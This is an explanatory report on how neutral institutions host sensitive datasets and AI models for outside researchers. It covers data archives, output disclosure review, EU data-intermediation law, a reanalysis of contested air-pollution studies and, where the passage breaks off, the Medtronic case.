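# Neutral Hosts for Sensitive Data and AI Models

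## What a neutral host does and what makes it neutral

A neutral host is an institution that holds someone else's data or AI model and lets outside researchers work on it but not take it away. It is separate from both the researchers and the asset owner, the body that has the legal right to the data or model and decides whether to hand it over. Social-science archives took on this role for survey records in the 1960s. Companies with health records or social media data have since tried versions of it. More recently, researchers have proposed that universities or public computing centres host the most advanced AI models so that outsiders can audit them.

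The asset owner worries about leaks, whether to a competitor, a journalist or somebody who wants to harm the people in the records. Researchers need close access to the asset, because the owner's prepared tables cannot answer questions the owner never thought of or would rather not hear. The public has good reason to doubt a reassuring result if the organisation with the most to lose from a bad one decided who could look and for how long.

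In AI, this conflict arises when outside evaluators test models before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed published reports by developers and these evaluators. Evaluators typically got limited access, information they often could not verify, and days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. But developers also have reason to worry about giving more access. An evaluator who can retrain a model or inspect its safety filters learns how to get round them, and one who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts for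 auditors and on-site document rooms. They argue this by analogy and did not test the methods on a frontier model.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), added two groups who can be harmed. Researchers risk lawsuits for breach of copyright, contract or terms of service, and people whose records an audit uses risk losing their privacy. A host that takes in a company's data therefore has a responsibility to people who never signed the agreement.

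### Four ways to give access

An asset owner who is willing to let outsiders look has four options:

- **Release a copy.** A statistics office removes the names from a survey and puts the file on its website.
- **Run the access itself.** Anthropic gave evaluators a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own terms.
- **Give the asset to a neutral host.** A university keeps a tax authority's records in a research enclave, a locked computing environment in which approved researchers analyse data they cannot copy out.
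- **Compute jointly inside a hardware enclave.** A developer's secret model and an evaluator's secret test questions meet inside a processor that encrypts its memory, so that the machine's operator can read neither.

Releasing a copy gives researchers the most freedom, but the owner can never take it back. Owner-run access is safe for the owner, who can end it at any moment, but every result depends on the owner's cooperation. A neutral host moves the trust to an institution with less at stake, which helps only if both sides trust it. A hardware enclave replaces much of that trust with attestation, a signed statement of which software the processor is running. However, Charnock and colleagues note that current designs still need all parties online at the same time, and that such tools must become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale.

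Structured access, a term common in AI policy, can apply to more than one item on this list. It means letting people use a model through an interface that permits some operations and blocks others, without releasing the model itself. Either a developer or a neutral host can run the interface, so the term doesn't specify who controls it.

### Six questions about neutrality

Neutrality comes in degrees, and a host's charter is a poor guide to it. It is more useful to ask who holds each of the powers in the arrangement:

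1. Who holds the copy? Whoever runs the machines can watch the work and can switch it off.
2. Who admits researchers? An owner who picks them has a fair idea of what they will ask.
3. Who reviews outputs? Research enclaves usually have an output review, a check by staff or software before results may leave, and the reviewer sees each finding first.
4. Who pays, and for how long ahead?
5. Who can withdraw the asset, and at what notice?
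6. Who controls publication? A right to delay a paper or demand cuts counts here as well as a veto.

These questions differ from those in the Five Safes, a framework that judges access by projects, people, data, settings and outputs. A host can be safe on all five while the asset owner still makes every decision.

Suppose newspapers accuse a lender, Marlow Credit, of turning down applicants from poor districts. Marlow denies it and deposits five years of loan applications with a university data centre. The university keeps the only research copy on its own servers, and Marlow has no login. A panel of university staff decides which researchers get access. Marlow may object to a researcher who works for a competitor, but the panel can overrule it. University staff also check the outputs for tables that would identify a borrower. Researchers may publish whatever they find, once Marlow has had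 thirty days to read the draft and point out factual errors.

The host may be less independent than it looks. Marlow pays four-fifths of the running costs through a grant that it renews each year, and the contract lets Marlow take the data back at ninety days' notice without giving a reason.

Suppose a researcher finds the discrimination. Marlow reads the draft during its thirty-day review and gives notice that it will withdraw its data. By the time a journal's referees ask for another test, the data are gone, and Marlow can tell reporters that nobody can reproduce the result, all without breaching the contract. The damage may start even earlier, because the admissions panel knows that Marlow renews the grant and may come to prefer applicants with mild questions without being asked to. Marlow's power to withdraw the data and its control of the funding weaken the university's control over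 decisions that are formally its own.

Under better terms, Marlow could pay five years in advance, and the university could keep a frozen copy of the data behind any paper still under review. But an exit right also has legitimate uses, such as when the host suffers a break-in or a borrower has a legal right to deletion. And a lender that can never get its data back may well decide not to deposit it, in which case the host would be independent but have no data for the researchers to study.

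### Neutrality in European law

Neutrality also has a legal definition, in the European Union's *Data Governance Act* (2022). The Act regulates "data intermediation services", businesses such as data marketplaces that connect data holders with people who want to use the data. Under Article 12(a), a provider must not use the data for any purpose other than making them available to users, and must run the service through a separate legal entity. According to the preamble, data holders will trust an intermediary more if it has no interest of its own in the data, and a company that also sells storage or AI tools has a conflict of interest unless it keeps the businesses apart.

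Under the rest of Article 12, a provider may not make its prices depend on whether a customer buys its other services. Its procedure for access must be fair, transparent and non-discriminatory, and it must keep a log of its activity. If it becomes insolvent, data holders must be able to get back the data it stores for them. National authorities can fine a provider, suspend its service or, after serious or repeated breaches, shut it down.

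This definition answers only some of the six questions. It sets firm rules on what the holder of the copy may do with it, and partly covers admission and money. On withdrawal it favours the asset owner, because a provider that offers tools for granting permission must also offer tools for revoking it. Article 12 sets no condition on output review or publication, so a provider could comply with all of it and still let the asset owner veto a paper. The law keeps the intermediary from having its own stake in the data, but it does not make the intermediary independent of the people who supply the data.

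Most academic hosts fall outside these rules. The Act covers services that aim to establish commercial relationships between an open-ended number of data holders and users. Its preamble excludes repositories that share research data on open-access principles, as well as services that only one data holder uses. Marlow's university would be excluded on the last ground alone. A separate regime for "data altruism organisations", which collect data that people and companies donate for the general interest, comes closer to requiring independence in the everyday sense. To register, an organisation must be not-for-profit and legally independent of any for-profit entity, and it must list its sources of income on a public website. A charity that depends on one company's grants could still qualify, but outsiders could learn of that dependence from the list.

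The EU may soon loosen these rules. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a package of amendments to EU digital law from November 2025, would repeal the Data Governance Act and move a streamlined version of its intermediation rules into the Data Act. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from the Council's rotating presidency dated 29 May 2026, would make registration voluntary and require "functional separation" instead of a separate legal person. A distinct unit within a larger company would presumably be enough. The presidency argued that the existing rules were too strict for providers to find a sustainable business model and that compulsion had created needless costs in a young market.

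Under the Commission's plan, only registered providers could use the EU's label for recognised intermediaries, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes. The digital rights group EDRi argues in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that voluntary registration with weaker duties could leave the label with little meaning. The loss of legal separation seems the more serious change for neutrality, because a separate company has its own accounts and directors, which an outsider can check far more easily than a division of labour between two departments.

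None of this had become law by late November 2026, so Article 12 still stood as enacted. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Talks could begin only once the European Parliament had adopted its own position, according to *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a note of 24 November by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. Two of the Parliament's committees had published a joint draft with new intermediation rules in June, as MLex reported in *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). EU leaders hope to finish by the end of 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026).

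### When the asset is an AI model

Marlow's loan records are a dataset. Suppose that it also deposits the AI model that scores its applicants.

A model of this kind is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training, which adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's answers. To run the model, a computer turns an input into numbers and puts them through a long series of calculations with the weights. The weights stay the same from one applicant to the next, but each input produces different intermediate results, called activations. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has a working copy of the model.

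A researcher with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. She can submit two applications that differ only in postcode and compare the scores, and NTIA judged that inputs and outputs may suffice for a study of unlawful discrimination. With white-box access, she can also read or change the model's internals. She could check the activations for signs that the model infers an applicant's district from his shopping habits, or fine-tune the model (train it further on examples she chooses) and see what changes. Charnock and colleagues place a "grey-box" level between the two, with a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word.

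The gap between these levels matters more for dangerous capabilities. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to attack a power station may still have the knowledge, and the filters around a public product can hide what the underlying model can do. Developers can reduce this problem by lending evaluators a version that does not refuse, which doesn't require giving them access to the model's internals. Even so, Charnock and colleagues hold that sampling a model's answers cannot support high confidence on its own. One organisation proposed close to the strictest possible standard when it told NTIA that auditors need the means to simulate what a thief could do with stolen weights.

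Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, so researchers need only computing power. Closed-weight models are harder, because outsiders can reach them only through the developer's or a licensed provider's service. Hosting a closed-weight model differs from hosting a dataset in ways that change the answers to the six questions.

Survey records can sit on an ordinary server, and a statistician can analyse them on modest equipment, but a large AI model needs many specialised processors to run. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. An Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the host would need 25 of them just to load the model. Each experiment then adds to the bill. A university that cannot pay it may accept the developer's offer of free computing, and if the model then runs on the developer's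 machines, the developer holds the copy again.

A copy of a model is also ready to use. Someone who steals the weights of a leading chatbot can run it the same day, sell access to it, or train it to stop refusing requests, whereas someone who steals Marlow's loan records has to do further work to profit from them. Most of the harm from stolen loan records falls on the borrowers. When a model is stolen, the developer loses exclusive control of its product, and the danger to everyone else depends on what the model can do.

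Output review gets harder as well. A clerk can check a table of loan approvals for cells with too few people, but it is much less clear what to look for in a few million activations, or when a set of harmless-looking numbers reveals a trade secret. Charnock and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which researchers reconstructed details of a model's size and architecture from the word probabilities the model returned.

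Finally, models go out of date quickly. A developer may replace one within months, whereas loan records from 2019 remain a good record of lending that year. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to the same version after an update, since otherwise nobody can repeat their tests. But a host that holds only the old version can say little about the product people are using by then, so its agreement must require the developer to deposit new versions and let the host keep the old ones.

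## Data archives and research enclaves, 1962 to today

Social scientists set up their first archives to share the cost of national surveys, which are expensive and produce more answers than the team running them usually has time to analyse. In 1962 a group of American universities founded a shared archive at the University of Michigan, now called the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR). Britain's Social Science Research Council followed in 1967 with a data bank at the University of Essex, which became the UK Data Archive. Researchers who wanted a survey received a copy, at first on punched cards or magnetic tape, and analysed it on their own university's computer.

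Archives still distribute most of their data this way. Akmon and Jekielek (2019), in *Restricting data's use*, report that ICPSR held more than 10,000 collections, and that about 1,670 of them, or one in six, included a restricted dataset. For the others, a user logs in, accepts the terms and downloads the file. Archive staff first remove or blur whatever could identify a respondent. They may turn dates of birth into age groups, states into regions and exact incomes into ranges, according to ICPSR's *Restricted-use Data Deposit and Dissemination Procedures* (2022).

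But blurring also removes details that researchers need. Someone studying how a factory closure affected nearby families needs to know where they lived, so a file that gives only the region is useless. Archives have given such researchers access to the detailed data through contracts, locked rooms and, more recently, remote connections.

### Contracts and their limits

ICPSR uses two contracts for restricted data. The first is a deposit agreement between the University of Michigan and the institution that supplies the data. A supplier can accept the standard terms online or negotiate its own agreement if the records are unusually sensitive. A negotiated agreement gives the supplier more say over who may use the data and how, and requires ICPSR to enforce those conditions.

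The second contract, the use agreement, binds the researcher's university as well as the researcher. Someone with legal authority to sign for the university must do so. Deans and department heads rarely have that authority, according to ICPSR's *The VDE Application Process*.

A researcher still needs only the use agreement to get a copy of a moderately sensitive file, through a method ICPSR calls secure download. She receives the file encrypted, keeps it on a computer without an internet connection or in a similarly isolated place, and at the end swears before a notary that she has destroyed it.

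This kind of contract deters carelessness, but ICPSR cannot monitor the computer where the data is used. ICPSR would not know if a researcher matched the records against public sources to identify the people in them, and a signed affidavit does not prove that its contents are true.

Akmon and Jekielek describe a case where the data's suppliers judged the risk of releasing a file too high. The Head Start Impact Study followed more than 4,000 children to assess Head Start, the US government's preschool programme for poor families. The research team had removed every name, but one file described the community around each preschool centre with public figures for its county and census tract. Each community's combination of figures was unique, so anyone with the public data could have identified each centre. The team and its government sponsor refused to let that file leave ICPSR, even for use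 on an isolated computer. ICPSR's system could not apply two access methods to the restricted files of one study, so staff split the study into two versions, one for download and one that researchers could use only on ICPSR's machines.

Public AI tools have added another way to break a data contract by accident. ICPSR's *October 2024 Council Minutes* (2025) report that many users do not know their terms forbid using such tools with the data. A student who has downloaded a file could break the contract by asking a public chatbot to tidy a table.

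### From the locked room to the remote desktop

The obvious alternative was to bring the researcher to the data. According to ICPSR's *Data Enclaves*, about 50 of its studies can still be used only in a room in Ann Arbor. They include records on prison inmates, victims of violence and serious offenders. The computer there has no internet connection and no working ports for a memory stick. A staff member inspects whatever researchers bring in, stays in the room throughout, and collects their notes for review before they leave.

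Rooms like this are secure but slow to work in. In the late 2000s, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) let researchers analyse detailed records at a few of its offices. Welpton, who worked at the ONS facility, recalls in *Celebrating 10 years of secure remote access in the UK* alarm clocks set for five in the morning and visits booked for half a day or a day at a time. Analysis involves trial and error, so a researcher who spotted a mistake on the train home had to book another visit.

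By then, researchers could already avoid the journey. Since the 1980s, the Luxembourg Income Study, a research centre that collects household income surveys from many countries, had let them send statistical programs over a computer network. The centre's computer ran each program and sent back the results. The data stayed at the centre, but researchers had to guess why a result looked odd because they couldn't see the records.

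NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, took a different approach with its Data Enclave, which gives users a remote workspace containing the data and statistical software. NORC developed it with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and launched it in 2006. NORC's sales page calls it the "first virtual research environment of its kind". That may be true of this design, but researchers had already been remotely analysing records held in Luxembourg for years. Welpton's account supports the narrower claim that NORC had such a service running before Britain did.

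Britain got its own remote research enclave in 2011. The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a public funder, had paid the UK Data Archive in 2009 to build what is now SecureLab, part of the UK Data Service. In August 2011 Welpton helped an economist at Swansea University make the first live connection, guiding her by telephone through a couple of attempts. Before then, she would have had to drive to the ONS office in Newport to do the same work.

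ICPSR now has its own remote workspace, the Virtual Data Enclave. For some studies, it also offers an online analysis system closer to the Luxembourg model, in which software applies the disclosure limits automatically.

### The Five Safes

People who run research enclaves needed a way to explain to nervous data owners why all this was safe enough. The framework that most British enclaves use for the purpose, the Five Safes, came out of the ONS, according to the UK Data Service, which helped to develop it. It breaks the decision to give access into five parts:

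- Safe projects: is this a proper use of the data? At SecureLab, data owners approve each project as being for the public good.
- Safe people: does the researcher have the training and permission to use the data?
- Safe data: how much has somebody already done to hide identities?
- Safe settings: does the computing environment prevent unauthorised use?
- Safe outputs: has somebody checked that the results give no one away?

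Stricter controls in one part can make up for weaker ones in another. A public download has no control over people, settings or outputs, so the data themselves must be nearly harmless. In an enclave, the data keep most of their detail, so the other four parts must be stricter. If the host also made the data as safe as possible, it would remove most of the detail that makes them worth applying for.

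### One application, step by step

Suppose a sociologist wants to know whether teenagers in remote areas vape more than those in cities. She applies for restricted data from Monitoring the Future, a survey of young Americans' drug use that ICPSR keeps in its Virtual Data Enclave. ICPSR's *Virtual Data Enclave (VDE) User Guide* (2025) describes the steps for its addiction and health archive, and other ICPSR archives differ in the details.

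1. **Application.** She has 3,800 characters to explain what the project would add and why she cannot do it with less sensitive data. She needs a doctorate or a similar final degree, and has to show experience with restricted data.
2. **Ethics approval.** An ethics board must approve the project or exempt it from review. The project's title has to match the one on the board's letter.
3. **The university's signature.** Her university signs the use agreement, normally as it stands. If its lawyers want changes, Michigan's research office may refuse them, and the discussion can add several months. The lawyers must ask again for the next project, even if Michigan has already accepted the same change.
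4. **Approval.** Everyone who will see the data watches a training video and takes a quiz, which they repeat each year. Access lasts two years, and she can apply to extend it.
5. **Analysis.** She logs in from her own computer to a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on ICPSR's servers. The system creates a new one at each login and blocks her from emailing files or copying them to her own machine. If she wants to bring in code she has already written, she sends it to the staff, who check it first.
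6. **Output review and release.** She puts her finished tables in a review folder, fills in a memo and emails the staff to say where the files are. The email must not contain a single result, even a simple average. Staff may ask for changes and check the tables again. Once they clear a table, she can publish it.

The enclave's software can stop a researcher from copying a file but not from photographing the screen, so a contract is still needed, though much less depends on it than before. ICPSR's use agreement forbids photographs, screenshots and handwritten notes. If the researcher works from home, she must keep the door shut and the screen out of view of the window.

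Suppose that her first table looks like this, with invented numbers:

| | City | Suburb | Small town | Remote area | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vapes daily | 61 | 48 | 22 | **4** | 135 |
| Does not | 739 | 652 | 278 | 96 | 1,765 |
| Total | 800 | 700 | 300 | 100 | 1,900 |

The reviewer sends it back because of the four daily vapers in remote areas. A second table that split the same group by sex and school year might show only one girl in her final year, and a classmate could work out who she is. ICPSR's usual minimum is ten people in a cell, according to ICPSR's *What are the Guidelines for Disclosure Protection and Output Vetting?*

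Blanking out the 4 would not hide it, because a reader could subtract the other three numbers in the row from 135, or 96 from 100. ICPSR therefore requires researchers to combine rows or columns. If she merges small towns with remote areas, the cell becomes 26 and the table can be released, though it is less useful for answering her question.

The reviewer also has to check what is already public. If a colleague on the project had published the small-town column alone, anyone could subtract its 22 daily vapers from the merged 26 and recover the 4. ICPSR's guidelines bar sets of tables that allow this kind of subtraction.

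Statistical models can leak data in a similar way. A regression with as many adjustable terms as there are groups in the data can reproduce every group's count exactly, so publishing its coefficients amounts to publishing the table. The guidelines rule out models that come close to this and normally require at least 50 observations. Individual studies can have their own limits. For the addiction archive, these limits are kept in a folder inside the enclave, and ICPSR tells researchers never to publish them.

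### Who decides at each host

These hosts use similar technology but differ in their answers to the six questions about neutrality. NORC tailors its enclave to each client, so several of its answers probably depend on the client's contract.

| | ICPSR secure download | ICPSR enclaves | SecureLab | NORC Data Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the working copy? | Researcher | ICPSR | UK Data Service | NORC |
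| Who admits researchers? | ICPSR staff, on terms agreed with the supplier | ICPSR staff, on terms agreed with the supplier | Data owners approve projects, within legal criteria | Probably the client |
| Who reviews outputs? | Researcher | ICPSR staff | Two trained staff | Probably set by contract |
| Who pays? | Mainly project sponsors, then member universities | Mainly project sponsors, then member universities | ESRC | Clients |
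| Who can withdraw the data? | Copies already out are hard to recall | Depends on the deposit agreement | Depends on the owner's agreement | Probably the client |
| Who controls publication? | Researcher, within the disclosure rules | Researcher, once staff clear the output | Researcher, once staff clear the output | Probably set by contract |

The two academic hosts differ most in who decides on access. ICPSR's staff usually decide, under conditions that the data supplier helped to write. At SecureLab, the data owner has a direct say in each project. The UK Data Service says that data providers and legislation set the criteria, and that these exclude some research and some researchers. When the pandemic closed universities, service providers had to negotiate new agreements with data providers before researchers could work from home.

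How much this matters depends on the data's owner. A statistics office usually has little at stake in a study of household spending, but a ministry may have more. In July 2025 the UK Data Service concluded a framework agreement with England's Department for Education, and the first dataset under it became available in August. Researchers could use such data to judge whether the department's policies work, which gives the department a reason to prefer some projects to others, even if it never acts on that reason.

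The people a dataset describes, as well as its owners, can have a say in how researchers use it. ICPSR holds a survey of Head Start centres that serve American Indian and Alaska Native families. Tribal communities took part on the condition that researchers would use the data with consideration for them, so a committee outside ICPSR reviews every research plan. Its members include tribal or Head Start representatives and experts on research in these communities. Akmon and Jekielek report that the committee also assesses how the team plans to publicise its findings. This review slows access and gives outsiders some influence over publication, but it also gives a say to people whom the other contracts leave out, and few hosts have anything like it.

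The academic hosts are fairly independent of data suppliers when it comes to publication. ICPSR treats a cleared table as public, and its standard procedure gives the supplier no right to read the draft paper before it is published. By contrast, Marlow Credit, the fictional lender in the previous section, had thirty days to review the draft and withdrew its data during that time.

Output review still gives the host some power over which results researchers can release. According to Scott, Lichtwardt and Woods in *UK Data Service SecureLab*, SecureLab has refused since 2019 to release any result that lacks a full citation of the data, even if the result is safe. The rule seems harmless and helps the people who collected the data get credit, but it has nothing to do with confidentiality, and a less scrupulous reviewer could add conditions that matter more.

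Disclosure rules protect organisations as well as people, which is a bigger problem for audits. ICPSR's guidelines can stop a researcher from ranking named organisations or reporting one organisation's results separately. This is sensible for a preschool centre that agreed to help with a study, but it would prevent auditors from reporting what they found about Marlow, which is the purpose of the audit. A host that audits companies would have to keep disclosure rules for borrowers but drop them for the company under investigation.

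NORC is harder to judge from outside. Its fact sheet lists the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Department of Agriculture's research service as clients. Another client is the Health Care Cost Institute, which pools insurers' claims. NORC's product page describes security and software but doesn't list fees, review times or publication rules. The enclave's level of independence may vary by client, since one might let researchers publish freely while another, using the same servers, reads every draft.

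### Numbers, delays and costs

Nearly all the performance figures for these hosts come from the hosts themselves, and many of the times are targets. ICPSR said in 2022 that it generally approved a complete application within two to four weeks, and its November 2025 guide gives the same range for applicants who request no changes to the agreement. Its demography archive says approval takes about one week. Neither estimate includes the time applicants spend getting ethics approval and a signature from their own university.

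The UK Data Service (2026) reported that access times for sensitive data had continued to fall in the year to March 2025, though its announcement included no figures.

Researchers wait a second time for output review. ICPSR aims for ten business days per request. SecureLab asks researchers to allow up to five working days, according to the UK Data Service. The University of Essex says two trained staff examine each output there. The ONS, which now runs its own remote service, has asked for at least ten working days, citing high demand in its *Service updates*.

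These specialised services handle more work than one might expect. Between July 2024 and March 2025, ICPSR completed 439 disclosure reviews, nearly fifty a month, and sent 164 packages of restricted data to 81 institutions, according to its *June 2025 Minutes* (2025). The UK Data Service reports that SecureLab released 458 outputs in its 2023–24 reporting year. The counts of reviews and outputs aren't directly comparable, because one request at ICPSR may need several reviews before any output is released.

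SecureLab had 828 users at the end of that year. Scott and colleagues had counted 952 active researchers around the beginning of 2022, and more than 1,500 since the service opened. The number may have fallen, or the service may have counted differently. NORC claims more than 1,000 users from over 100 public and private organisations. None of these figures measures how many people gave up before they got access, which would be a better test of whether access is too hard to get.

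Most researchers pay little or nothing in fees. ICPSR charges nothing for most of its restricted data, though some studies have a per-user fee. Anyone who needs the room in Ann Arbor pays for travel and lodging. The ONS service is free to researchers because public money covers it, according to ADR UK, a partnership that supports research on government records. Fees are a smaller burden than the time researchers spend and the wages of the staff who check their work.

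Little public information exists about breaches. Akmon and Jekielek, who both worked with ICPSR's data, call violations by users rare but give no count. ICPSR treats any failure to follow the enclave's rules as a data breach, so a count could include anything from a handwritten note to a stolen file. It would be more useful to know how often someone outside the project learned something about a respondent, and how often that did harm.

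Researchers complain most about delay. Suppose a journal's referee asks the sociologist for one more table. She runs the analysis in an afternoon and submits it. The staff take ten business days to respond, then ask her to merge two columns. She merges them and waits another ten days. A small change has taken a month, even though the staff met their target both times. Welpton, who strongly supports remote access, concedes that for some researchers "some access will continue to mean no access".

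The archives reply, in part, that applicants cause many of the delays. ICPSR's demography staff say they commonly send back first applications, which are rarely flawless. They also want final, clearly labelled tables, at most 100 pages at a time. SecureLab's staff make a similar request, and Scott adds that the staff must carry out the checks for legal and practical reasons. Welpton also defends the data owners, arguing that they take most of the risk if something goes wrong and get too little credit for granting access.

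These are reasonable points, but they do not excuse every delay. If nearly everyone fails a form the first time, the form is probably part of the problem. The months that lawyers can spend on a use agreement look even harder to justify, since a change that Michigan has already accepted for one project at a university is unlikely to be dangerous in the next. Output review has a better reason to be slow, because somebody has to compare the new table with the old ones, and a hurried reviewer may miss that subtracting one from another would identify four teenagers. Some British enclave staff favor software that screens each output first and leaves the decision to a person, which could shorten the queue while keeping the check.

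The same timetable would seriously hinder an audit of a new AI model. Outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a ten-day output review would have outlasted their access. A host for AI models would need much faster review, or longer access than developers have usually given.

### Who pays, and what happened in 2025

An archive has to look after its data for decades, but much of its money comes from grants that end after a few years. In the year to June 2024, ICPSR had revenues of $27.4 million, with 73% from sponsored projects and 17% from membership fees. Many of the sponsors are federal agencies that pay ICPSR to look after data from studies they funded, so the agency that pays may also help decide who gets access. The National Institute on Drug Abuse, for instance, funds the archive that holds the sociologist's vaping data.

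Marlow's four-fifths share of its host's costs was only slightly higher. ICPSR is in a stronger position than Marlow's university because it has more than 160 sponsored projects, and no single sponsor could close it by leaving. But one change of government can affect many of its sponsors at once.

In October 2024 the chair of the ICPSR council's budget committee told members that a surplus of $1 million on a budget of $30 million was too small for the swings in funding he expected. In the following months the federal government ended grants to ICPSR from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the National Science Foundation and the Institute of Museum and Library Services.

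In June 2025 Margaret Levenstein, then ICPSR's director, told the council that ICPSR was not in financial distress, and she expected a surplus of $1.6 million for the year. ICPSR also had about $10 million in reserve, which Levenstein wanted to raise to about $15 million, half of a year's total spending. For the year to June 2026 the council approved a budget with a surplus of only $450,000, which would leave less room to absorb another round of cuts. Members' budgets were also under pressure, and Sweden planned to end its national membership after that year.

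The cuts damaged the data more than the finances. Levenstein called the loss of the CDC grant particularly painful and saw it as part of a federal retreat from certain kinds of data. She reported that questions about gender identity and sexuality were disappearing from datasets, and that researchers were censoring themselves under pressure over federal funding. A funder can therefore shape what an archive holds without withdrawing any files, by no longer paying researchers to ask certain questions.

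The government can also change who can use an archive's data. In 2025 ICPSR was taking legal advice on new US restrictions on sharing "bulk data" with users in six countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A researcher in one of these countries may be unable to log in even after meeting the requirements of both ICPSR and the data's supplier.

In 2025, ICPSR staff also downloaded copies of more than 1,500 government datasets that they thought were at risk of deletion, and federal employees whose offices were about to close sent more. Many of these datasets went into DataLumos, ICPSR's public collection of endangered government data. The Data Rescue Project's *Thank you Maggie Levenstein, outgoing ICPSR Director* later reported that the project's volunteers had loaded more than 4,000 datasets into DataLumos since February 2025. The campaign also brought ICPSR more individual donations in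 six months than it had ever received before.

Volunteers could do this because the files were on public websites. They could not have saved confidential records this way. If an agency deletes confidential records, a copy survives only if a host already holds one under an agreement that lets it keep the data even if the agency changes its mind.

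## Independent custody of contested health data, from the 1990s

Most research in the archives does not threaten anyone's business. If a study finds that teenagers in remote areas vape more than teenagers in cities, no company has to change its product. An audit is harder to host because its findings may hurt someone who controls the data or funds the work.

Three American disputes over health data came closer to an audit. In the late 1990s, industry and regulators fought over two studies that linked air pollution to early deaths. In 2011, critics accused researchers for the device maker Medtronic of leaving side effects out of their studies of a bone-growth product. In 2019, the largest US health insurer stopped sharing its records with a database on medical prices. In each case, an outside institution stood between the asset owner and the researchers, though the institutions' powers differed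 considerably.

### Rechecking two air-pollution studies

The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults in the north-east and midwest of the United States for 14 to 16 years from the mid-1970s. It reported in 1993 that mortality was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A larger study in 1995 used American Cancer Society (ACS) records on 552,138 adults and found a 17% difference in mortality between the most and least polluted of 50 cities. Both studies linked the higher mortality to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across and come largely from burning fuel.

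In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on these studies to set a new limit on fine particles. Industry and members of Congress wanted to see the data. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* recounts that Harvard's researchers had promised the participants confidentiality and would not publish their health records, so opponents called the work "secret science".

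A third body, the Health Effects Institute (HEI), provided a way out. HEI is a research organisation founded in 1980. It normally gets half its money from the EPA and half from companies that make or sell motor vehicles and engines, 28 of them at the time. In April 1997 a dean at Harvard's School of Public Health asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis and offered it the original data. The ACS later did the same. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes what followed in unusual detail.

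HEI's board first appointed a panel of nine experts to run the project. The board ruled out anyone who had worked on the two studies but did not automatically exclude people who had taken a public position on the new limit. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of the evidence. A separate advisory board included scientists from the EPA and the oil company Mobil, as well as an official of the car workers' union.

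Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The panel checked whether the leading applicants had advocated for or against the new limit, had close ties to Harvard or the original authors, or had taken part in the EPA's review of the science. It chose a group from Canadian universities led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

The data moved under a memorandum that HEI, the panel, the original investigators and Krewski's team all signed in March 1998. Its main terms were:

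- The original investigators and their institutions kept ownership of the original data.
- The reanalysis had to take place in a dedicated, secure computing facility, and nobody could pass the original data on without the original investigators' written consent.
- HEI could keep full copies of the new programs and results, but not of the original records.
- Once HEI had published its report, all copies of the original data had to go back to the investigators, unless they agreed to another way of disposing of them.
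- The original investigators could comment on the results, and HEI would print their comments. They answered questions about their earlier work but took no part in the reanalysis.

Krewski's team first audited a sample of the original records and found a few errors in coding and in which people the studies had counted. Correcting them made no material difference. The team then repeated the original calculations and got 28% for the Six Cities Study, against the published 26%, and 18% for the ACS study, against 17%.

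Repeating a calculation checks only the arithmetic, so the team also tested the method by analysing the data in other ways. When the team allowed for the fall in pollution in the six cities during the study, the link between fine particles and deaths became much weaker but remained statistically significant. In the ACS data, the link also weakened when the team added sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes from burning coal and oil. Neighbouring cities tend to have similar air and similar death rates, so they do not count as fully separate pieces of evidence. Correcting for this also reduced the estimates.

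The team concluded that more than one component of polluted air might be responsible for the deaths. HEI's reviewers agreed, and added that no single epidemiological study can prove a cause. The EPA's opponents could therefore quote parts of the report. That is better evidence of HEI's independence than a plain endorsement would have been, since half of HEI's money came from the EPA, which had relied on the studies.

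The audit didn't end the argument. In 2018, when the EPA proposed a rule on transparency in regulatory science, the epidemiologist Enstrom (2018) wrote in support of it that his own reanalysis of the ACS participants had found no robust link between fine particles and total deaths. His account of his own work carries less weight than an audit that other scientists reviewed, done by a team that a mixed panel chose. But HEI had arranged access for only one team, once. The original records were back at Harvard and the ACS, so a later sceptic could not check them by applying to HEI.

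### Medtronic pays for a review of its own product

Surgeons treat some back pain by fusing two vertebrae, traditionally using bone from the patient's hip. Medtronic sold an alternative called Infuse, which contains recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 (rhBMP-2), a laboratory-made protein that stimulates bone growth.

Aspenberg (2011), in *Under-reported complications related to BMP use in spine surgery*, noted that 13 early industry-sponsored trials with 780 patients had reported no complications due to bone morphogenetic protein (BMP). Regulators' databases and studies without industry money had recorded serious ones, including swelling that blocked the airway. A US Senate inquiry found that Medtronic had been heavily involved in drafting and editing journal articles by doctors it paid as consultants, according to *A Narrative Review on Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein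 2*.

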